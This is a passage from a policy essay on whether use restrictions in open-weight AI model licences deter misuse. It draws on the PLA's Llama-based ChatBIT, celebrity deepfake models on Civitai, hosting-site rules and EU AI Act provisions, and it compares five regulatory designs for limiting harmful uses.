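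Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of enforcement. That may be right, but carelessness would explain their data just as well. About 30% of the derived models had a description page containing words such as "automatically generated", so some uploaders may have let a tool fill in the page. The 85% of links with an unchanged licence don't prove that people respected it either, because many of the parent models were permissively licensed to begin with and uploaders can copy a label without thinking about it.

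None of these studies observed what people did with the models. Someone can display a licence's ban on harassment and still use the model to harass people, while a company can use a copy of Command A wrongly labelled MIT without doing any harm. Losing the terms still matters because they can't deter the next user, who never sees them. Some of these problems would be easy to repair. A prototype tool built by Jewitt and colleagues could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects. It can't resolve every conflict over a non-commercial model, since a company that wants to sell its product has to choose a different model or pay for commercial rights.

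### The Chinese military and Llama

The clearest case of a forbidden use that went ahead was reported in November 2024. According to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report, six researchers from three Chinese institutions had described in a paper that June how they used Meta's Llama to build a tool for possible military use. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

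The researchers fine-tuned Llama 13B on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They called the result ChatBIT and reported that it reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance. They did not say in their paper exactly what ChatBIT was for, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. The reports do not show that soldiers ever used it.

Meta replied that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta’s AI Technology for Military Purposes* adds that Meta then updated Llama's usage policies, which had at first ruled out military and nuclear uses. The reports mention no legal action against the researchers, and Meta could not take back the weights.

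Detection was easy because the researchers had published a paper naming the model they used, so *p* in the deterrence model was close to 1. But *q* was close to zero, since Meta would have had to persuade a court, probably in China, to act against a Chinese military institute. The researchers' openness suggests that they either didn't know about the ban or didn't worry about it. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the Llama 3 policy also prohibits military applications and that enforcing it remains a challenge.

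*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, published by Profit by Pakistan Today, quotes William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, who told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar". He was talking more about scientific collaboration than about licences, but his point applies even more strongly to published weights. A Chinese laboratory would have little reason to break Meta's terms today, because Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models.

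### Deepfakes made with open image models

Image generators provide much more evidence of misuse, because people share the modified models publicly. For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt searched Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for versions that produce pictures of a particular real person. They found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. They also examined about 2,000 deepfake models based on Stable Diffusion and a newer generator called Flux more closely, and found that 96% depicted women. Many of the Civitai models had tags or descriptions that hinted at sexual images. Some of the targets were little known, including one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

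Making such a model can take as little as twenty photographs, a good home computer and about 15 minutes. The user adds a small set of extra weights to the original model and trains only those, a technique called LoRA.

Stable Diffusion's original licence forbids using the model to defame, disparage or harass people. Someone who makes sexual images of a real woman to humiliate her breaks that term, so the licence covered this harm but did not prevent it. Not all of the 34,439 models are evidence of a breach, however. A flattering portrait of an actor, made without his consent, may violate his rights in some countries without being harassment under the licence. Nobody knows how many images people have made with these models.

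Whether a licence could deter misuse of Flux depends on the version. Its developer, Black Forest Labs, released one version under Apache 2.0, which has no use restrictions, and another under a non-commercial licence. A person who makes sexual deepfakes with the Apache version may be committing a crime but isn't breaking the licence. The same is true of phishing with Cohere's Command A+ or hacking with Mistral Large 4, whose licence has no known rules on harm. These cases aren't failures of deterrence, because the developers didn't try to forbid the use.

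A purely non-commercial term would also do little to stop the deepfake models. Civitai lets users tip one another in a currency called Buzz, and deepfake models had received about 1.5 million Buzz, worth roughly $1,500. They had been downloaded almost 15 million times, so the tips came to about a hundredth of a cent per download. Most of the people making these models were not doing it for money, so a ban on commercial use would not have affected them.

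#### The same models on two sites

Hawkins and colleagues counted deepfake versions on both Civitai and Hugging Face.

| Model family | Deepfake share on Hugging Face | Deepfake share on Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

The developers' licences were the same on both sites, so they can't explain the gap, but the sites' own rules might. Hugging Face prohibits content published without the consent of the people it represents, while Civitai bans suggestive pictures of real people on its pages but does not clearly ban the models that can make them. Other factors may also contribute to the gap. The researchers included only LoRA models from Civitai, the type in which deepfakes are concentrated, and people who want to share deepfakes probably go to the site where others already do.

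Civitai's record on child abuse material is better evidence that a host can limit misuse. It forbids photorealistic depictions of minors, and the study found no models designed to produce them. Civitai also reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and that it removes between five and ten models a month. Neither a licence nor the criminal law had deterred the people who made those attempts. The uploader can still use a blocked model at home, but thousands of others can't download it from Civitai.

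### Stronger models under looser licences

In July 2024, someone who wanted a powerful open-weight model had a reason to break Mistral's terms. Mistral licensed Mistral Large 2 only for research, and Willison's *Mistral Large 2* noted at the time that the model beat the much larger Llama 3.1 405B at code and mathematics in Mistral's own tests. The extra value *v* in the deterrence model was therefore probably substantial for some companies.

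It has since shrunk or disappeared for most purposes, because Mistral, Cohere and LG have all put leading models under Apache 2.0. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) calls Large 3 the company's most capable model up to then, and Artificial Analysis' *Cohere* page ranks Command A+ and North Mini Code as Cohere's most intelligent models. TII's Falcon-H1 still has a custom licence, but its largest version has only 34 billion parameters.

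K-EXAONE's first version shows how quickly a restricted model can lose its advantage. The Korea Times (2026) reported in January that it ranked seventh in the world among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' index. After its successor came out that summer, Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE (Reasoning)* page listed the first version at 14 points on a newer edition of the index, below the median of 19 for open models of similar size.

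Other companies' models are stronger still. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' Japanese-language comparison page, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, listed the following scores on an index that combines nine tests of general ability.

| Model | Score | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | Custom; large sellers of the model as a service need a separate licence |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | The related V4 Pro is under MIT |
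| GLM-5.3 | 32 | The earlier GLM-5.2 is under MIT |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | Custom; companies that sell hosted models need a separate licence |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 20 | Apache 2.0 |

If DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 have the same licence as those related models, at least two permissively licensed models outperform the best restricted model from the four developers. The fraudster doesn't need them, because the terms that protect Moonshot's revenue don't affect him and he can use the strongest model in the table without breaking those terms.

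A criminal wants a model that is capable and also won't refuse. In Mistral's cybersecurity tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused only about half of the malicious requests, far fewer than Large 4. It was also the stronger of the two permissively licensed options in spring 2026, scoring 52 against 37 for Command A+ (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026; *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+*, 2026). Someone planning an attack could therefore have downloaded one model with more capability, fewer refusals and no use restrictions.

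If a good substitute were available, the software firm's extra profit from using Command A might drop from $400,000 to $20,000, and the investor's review alone would then be enough to make it comply. The fraudster's extra profit might drop from $5,000 to nothing, so he would have no reason to break Cohere's licence. Cohere would have fewer breaches, but the fraudster would use the substitute to send victims the same number of e-mails.

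Specialised models have fewer substitutes. Mistral's speech generator, Voxtral TTS, is under CC BY-NC 4.0, according to rgb.ir's *What Mistral AI builds*. If it imitated a rare accent better than any permissively licensed model, a telephone scammer would benefit from using it. A licence restriction could prevent the most harm in such a case, where no other available model has the same harmful capability. But the scammer's chance of facing a sanction would remain just as low.

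### Where licences probably do have an effect

Licence terms are most likely to deter companies, which have lawyers, customers who ask what is in a product, and investors who check. LG said that it moved K-EXAONE 2.0 to Apache 2.0 to promote adoption, and Cohere marketed Command A+ partly on its lack of licence restrictions. Both statements suggest that the old terms had kept some companies away, but neither company has published figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. Compliance by companies also does more to protect revenue than to improve safety.

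Hosting companies can help deter people who would ignore a licence by declining to offer the model. At least one host apparently declined to carry models under Mistral's Research License. If no host offers a large model, a fraudster has to run it himself. If he expected to gain $5,000 using a hosted model, and running it himself costs $6,000 more, he would lose money. This works best for models too big for a home computer. It also requires hosts to turn away permissively licensed alternatives, which they have no reason to do.

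A clear rule can help people who mean well but haven't thought about a risk. An employee whose manager wants to post fake reviews written with Command A can point out that Cohere's policy forbids this, without having to predict whether Cohere would sue. Vague terms, such as LG's broad ban on causing harm, are less useful because they would not settle the disagreement.

Licence terms also give the developer grounds to act after misuse. Meta could call PLA researchers' use of its model unauthorised only because its policy prohibited it. If the researchers had instead worked for an American defence contractor with assets and other business with Meta, the same accusation could have led to a serious dispute. Including a few precise prohibitions takes a developer little effort, and they may help against the occasional offender it can identify and hold to account.

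### Why deterred misuse is hard to observe

The Llama case and the deepfake models show that use restrictions don't stop everyone, but they can't show what share of people the restrictions stopped. Suppose 1,000 people consider using a model for fraud and the licence deters 900 of them, leaving 100 who go ahead. If only 100 people had considered it and the licence had deterred none, the same number would have gone ahead. If researchers discovered ten of those 100 in each case, the public record would be the same.

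Comparing models with and without use restrictions doesn't show whether the restrictions deter misuse, because the models also differ in strength, size, popularity and readiness to refuse, any of which could affect how often people misuse them. People who misuse a model also rarely name it. The Chinese researchers named theirs because they were writing an academic paper, and the uploaders on Civitai did so because others needed to know which base model to use, but a fraudster has neither reason.

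A developer could run a better test by changing the licence on weights it has already published, keeping everything else about the model the same. Researchers would measure the share of uploaded derivatives that were harmful in the six months before and after the change, then compare the result with a similar model whose licence did not change. TII's change to the Falcon-40B licence removed a royalty rather than a list of harmful uses, so it did not test this. Cohere could run such a test with Command A by dropping the acceptable use policy and keeping the non-commercial term. Researchers would still see only misuse that leaves a public trace.

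## Whether a public regime could build on licences

A government that wants to limit how people use open-weight models can rely on developers' licences, strengthen those licences, or regulate without them. The five designs below range from private lawsuits, where the state provides only the courts, to a statute that bans a use. The designs that rely on a licence are weak against people who never accepted one, and most of them do nothing about a model released under Apache 2.0.

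### Private suits alone

At present, the developer writes the licence terms and can sue users who break them. The state contributes only contract and copyright law.

Contractor and colleagues worried that a large corporation might break the responsible-use terms of a system that an independent developer had shared on GitHub. Many such developers are volunteers and could not afford to sue. Cohere and Mistral could afford to, but they have little to gain from suing over misuse.

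Enforcing licences through private suits probably costs taxpayers almost nothing, and banks and insurers probably obey licences without being sued. But these firms were unlikely to run phishing campaigns anyway, so their compliance does little to prevent that kind of misuse.

### Standard clauses that third parties may enforce

A legislature or standards body could publish a set of clauses that give outsiders the right to sue, and developers could choose to adopt them. Contract law already allows this in some places, including England, where an outsider can enforce a term if the contract says so.

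Much of the wording that a public regime would need already exists. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website that generates licences from ten mandatory and 15 optional clauses. People used it to create 308 licences in 14 months. The paper also suggests a public forum for reporting violations, though a right to sue would go further.

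Suppose a charity for fraud victims learns that a call centre in Leeds is using Cohere's Command A to run a scam. If the licence had a clause letting third parties enforce it, the charity could ask a court to stop the call centre without first persuading Cohere to act. The charity would still have to show that the call centre had accepted the licence, and reporting the scam to the police would probably be more effective.

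Critics could object that competitors and campaign groups would use vague clauses to harass people who have done no harm. Under LG's ban on causing financial harm, a restaurant might sue over an accurate bad review. The law could reduce this risk by letting only injured people and regulator-approved organisations sue, and only under precise clauses.

The bigger limitation is that developers would have to opt in. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Permissive licences covered 61.4% of them, and only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. The paper proposes standard use policies combined with licences written for open weights.

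### Required licence terms

A statute could require developers to include certain terms in the licence for any weights they publish. A regulator could check compliance by reading the licence, and developers could no longer choose plain Apache 2.0.

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 places a similar requirement on large providers of image, video and audio generators. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company by contract to keep the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. The provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the company has removed this ability. A provider with a few known customers can do this, but Cohere could not do the same with a reposted copy of Command A, because it would not know whom to notify.

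The strongest objection is that the state would be requiring developers to write licence terms that nobody enforces. Supporters could reply that a uniform text is easier to learn than dozens of variants, and that the state could add its own penalty for a breach. But such a penalty would in effect ban the use that the licence prohibits, and the state could do that without the licence.

### Duties on hosting sites

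The state could require sites such as Hugging Face to check who downloads certain models, keep a record and remove forbidden copies. Most current gates are much weaker. Longpre and colleagues note that users often have to share only a username and an e-mail address. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to let people report illegal content. California's legislature went further in 2025 and barred sites from knowingly offering generators that lack the required marking. As passed, that rule starts in 2027.

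When one site tightens its rules, image models can reappear on a less strict one. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found 23,947 models tailored to uses that the major model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict. The total includes copies on different sites, and sites had mirrored about 41% of the models from one another. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, large numbers of its models appeared on CivArchive, a site with no content policy. About 12% of the models that Wang and colleagues found on CivArchive had already been banned elsewhere.

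Not all of this material is illegal. Most of the models produce sexual or nude images, which many countries allow, and only 935 were meant to imitate real people. Still, a dangerous model could escape control in the same way. CivArchive also mainly links to files on other platforms, so a law that covers only sites storing the weights could miss it.

Some makers of these models put banned words in their own descriptions so that stricter sites will block attempts to re-upload the model. The sites' moderation protects their work more reliably than a licence would.

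Identity checks would also burden honest users. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) sorted user discussions on Hugging Face by topic. Access was the most common topic in the access and licensing category, with 85 discussions, mostly requests to use gated models. A reasonable compromise would be to check identity only for a few models with unusually dangerous abilities, starting before anyone downloads them. Some copies would still leak, but fewer people would find them than if they were on the largest site.

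### A ban on the use itself

A statute can forbid a harmful use even if the licence permits it, as laws against fraud and hacking already do. The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, has applied since 2 December 2026.

The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text. It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The duties differ for suppliers and users:

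- A supplier breaks the law if the system is meant for this purpose. It also does so if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.
- A user breaks the law only by using the system to make such material.

The Act generally excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but this exclusion does not cover prohibited practices. The Act therefore covers anyone who offers a nudification service built on an Apache-licensed model, and nobody has to prove that copyright protects the weights or that the operator accepted any terms.

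According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go directly to court. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized firms. The maximum fine would therefore be €700 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion and €140,000 for a start-up with a turnover of €2 million.

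#### Where the ban meets open weights

The non-profit AI Forensics gave popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face a photograph of a woman and a plain request to make her topless (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Seven of the top nine produced the image, and only 3% of the tools audited had any moderation. These tools ran on Hugging Face's website and needed no modification, so similar ones would probably fall under the ban today if they still lack safeguards.

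The ban is harder to apply to bare weights because it covers AI systems, and a file of weights usually becomes part of a system only when someone adds the software to run it. It is also unclear whether training a small deepfake add-on counts as a "significant" technical change. If it does, the developer of the original model may not be responsible for the result. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

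According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the amending law mentions several safeguards, including filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and checking prompts and outputs. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the checks and can often undo the refusal training. Filtering the data is more durable because the user would have to train the model on the missing material.

The ban is narrower than some licences in one respect, because the Act does not impose duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A man who makes fake nudes of a colleague at home may therefore be outside the ban, although national criminal law may cover him. If he uses the original version of Stable Diffusion to make them and does so to harass her, he breaks the model's licence, though that may have little practical effect.

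Sceptics can object that anonymous operators will ignore a statute as easily as a licence. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the ban, and the authorities have tools that a licensor lacks. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

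### Testing the five designs

The table applies each design to four difficult cases.

| Design | Copy already downloaded | Anonymous user | Host abroad | Developer prefers a permissive licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private suits** | Existing terms still apply, but new ones are hard to add | The developer cannot find the user | The developer must complain or sue abroad | No use restriction to enforce |
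| **Standard clauses with third-party rights** | Helps only if the licence already has the clauses | More people are looking, but they still need a name | Outsiders must sue abroad | The developer does not adopt the clauses |
| **Required licence terms** | No effect on earlier releases | The user can ignore the terms | The developer may publish from another country | Works for new releases within the state's reach |
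| **Duties on hosting sites** | No effect on private copies | Identity checks help at the first download only | Little effect unless the state can block the site | Works whatever the licence |
| **Ban on the use** | Applies | Applies, but the police must find the user | Applies to supply and use in the country; hard to enforce abroad | Works whatever the licence |

A use ban is the only design that applies to a copy somebody downloaded years ago under Apache 2.0. Its main weakness is that violations are hard to detect, which no licence would solve either. Duties on hosting sites complement it best, because they slow the spread of a model before anyone breaks the ban.

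### The AI Act's exemption for open-source models

The AI Act also gives licences a small role of their own. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence escapes three of them:

- writing technical documentation for the AI Office
- giving information to companies that build the model into their products
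- appointing a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere.

The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model that uses all of its 100 billion parameters for each token would reach that level after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers of such models must notify the Commission and take safety and security measures, even if the models are open source.

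The European Commission's 2025 guidelines explain which licences qualify for the exemption. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that a developer loses the exemption if it limits the model to non-commercial or research use, or requires an extra licence from anyone with more than a certain number of users. Requiring separate commercial licences for particular uses has the same effect. The guidelines suggest the following results for the four developers' models.

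| Model | Likely to qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Command A, EXAONE 4.0, Mistral Large 2 | No | Non-commercial or research use only |
| Devstral 2 | No | Large companies need a separate licence |
| Mistral Large 4, Falcon-180B | No | Companies that sell hosted models need separate permission |
| Falcon 3 | Perhaps | Depends on how the Commission views the use policy |
| Command A+, K-EXAONE 2.0, Mistral Large 3 | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk | Apache 2.0 |

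Developers may check users' identities for safety and security without losing the exemption, as long as they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. Collecting personal data for marketing would be a problem, because the Commission treats it as a form of payment.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Developers of models released before August 2025, such as Falcon 3, have until August 2027 to comply.

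#### Whether it rewards dropping use restrictions

The exemption mostly rewards developers for dropping restrictions that protect revenue. The guidelines allow specific safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. A precise ban on using a model to attack hospital computers would probably qualify, but LG's ban on causing any financial or emotional harm probably would not.

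Developers also have some incentive to drop safety terms. Elsewhere, the guidelines expect a licence to allow use without restrictions other than those on attribution and redistribution. A developer that keeps a list of forbidden uses therefore has to argue that the list fits the exception. A cautious lawyer would recommend Apache 2.0 because it avoids that argument.

The incentive is probably weak, because the exemption saves developers only some paperwork and, for Cohere, LG and TII, the cost of a representative. Cohere and LG gave other reasons for moving to Apache 2.0. The Commission could remove most of the remaining incentive by publishing a short list of safety clauses that developers can include without losing the exemption.

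### A clause against unsupervised agents

Suppose the EU decides that AI should serve only as a tool and requires every licence on open weights to include the clause "may not be run as an agent that acts without human approval".

#### Drafting the clause

An agent is usually a model plus a program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step, carries it out and returns the result to the model. The weights are the same whether the model runs as an agent or answers single questions, so the clause restricts the software around the model, which the user can write in an afternoon.

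"Approval" is the hardest word to define. Suppose a programmer at the hotel software firm asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent takes 400 steps. If she has to approve every step, at ten seconds each, she will spend more than an hour on approvals and soon start clicking without reading. If her first instruction counts as approval of everything that follows, almost any agent complies, because somebody always starts it.

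A better clause would list the actions that need individual approval, such as paying money, deleting data, writing to strangers, or running commands on computers the operator does not control. Perhaps three of the 400 steps would then need her attention. The clause could also require a log, so an inspector could later check who approved what.

#### Release from four countries

Mistral, a French company, would have to comply. Cohere, LG and TII would too if the rule followed the AI Act. Under that Act, uploading a model to a public site for download in the EU places it on the EU market. Collecting a fine from TII, a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi, would be difficult, though the EU could ask Hugging Face to block the model.

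The three foreign developers could instead forbid use of the model in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a clear exclusion shifts the duties to whoever builds the model into a product for the EU market. This is one of the few cases in which a licence term changes who must obey public law. The exclusion would not stop a private person in Europe from downloading the files.

The rule also could not add the clause to models already released under Apache 2.0, because that licence grants irrevocable rights. Mistral would have to accept limits on agentic coding, a main selling point of Large 4, while users could run older models without those limits.

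#### A derivative and a private user

Next, someone in Lisbon fine-tunes the new Mistral model to write better Portuguese and uploads it as "Apache 2.0", without the clause. This mistake is likely. Laufer and colleagues found that uploaders made the same change to derivatives of Gemma, although Google's terms required them to pass on a copy of the agreement.

The AI Act's present rules would not help much. As a rough guide, the Commission treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If Mistral trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, the Portuguese version would need about 5 trillion more to exceed that threshold. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens uses less than 0.001 per cent of the original compute. The new law would need to impose a separate duty on anyone who republishes a model.

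Finally, a man in Lyon downloads the Portuguese version and lets it answer his e-mails and trade with his savings while he sleeps. He has never seen the clause. Mistral cannot see what he does and loses nothing from it. A statute that copied the AI Act's exception for personal use would not apply to him either.

The EU would achieve more by requiring businesses to get human approval for the listed actions, whichever model they use, and to let inspectors read their logs. Hosting companies that run agents for customers could build in the approval step. These measures would not apply to the man in Lyon, but they would cover firms whose agents handle other people's money and data, including firms that run Apache-licensed models.

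### The dispute over costs

Open-source advocates object to use restrictions on principle. They hold that people should be free to run software for any purpose, study it, share it and distribute modified versions. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition, has extended these freedoms to AI. McDuff and colleagues explain that the OSI began work on its Open Source AI Definition partly in response to licences with use restrictions. Under version 1.0, developers should also release their training code and, where possible, their training data.

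The OSI and the EU use "open source" differently. Command A+ can qualify under the AI Act without releasing its training data, but an Apache licence on its weights is not enough to satisfy the OSI. A model whose licence includes a narrow ban on cyberattacks might qualify under the Act but could not meet the OSI's definition.

The practical objections are that licence terms are vague and that they deter research. Laufer and colleagues counted 162 types of licence on Hugging Face. If a lawyer charged $400 an hour and took four hours to review a custom licence, a research team comparing ten models under ten such licences would pay $16,000. A bank could afford that, but a doctoral student would probably leave the restricted models out. A security researcher might avoid them too, because testing whether a model can write malware looks much like the use the licence forbids.

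Restrictions may also discourage people from improving a model. Contractor and colleagues, who support such restrictions, cite research in which ordinary software with more permissive licences attracted more community contributions.

Supporters reply that most of these problems come from bad drafting. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, argue for standard clauses that can be adapted for fields such as medicine. An explicit exception for safety testing would help the security researcher. Supporters also have some backing from PEReN, a French government centre of expertise on digital regulation. It prefers very open models whose licence "does not allow unethical usage", though that phrase is as vague as the terms critics object to.

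Not all supporters of such clauses want governments to impose them. In their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues present the clauses as an option for developers and accept that fears they could slow research and cause confusion are justified. They describe adoption as growing, but in their 2025 count, responsible-use licences covered only 12.1% of models, while open-source licences covered 61.5%. The responsible-use share had been about twice as high in their January 2024 count.

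Neither side has measured the research that restrictions prevent or the harm they avert. The advocates have the better case against broad or compulsory clauses, because these burden people who read licences, while their benefits depend on changing the behaviour of people who mostly don't read them. Their case is weaker against a short, standard ban on a few serious crimes, with an exception for research, because almost no honest user would have to change anything.
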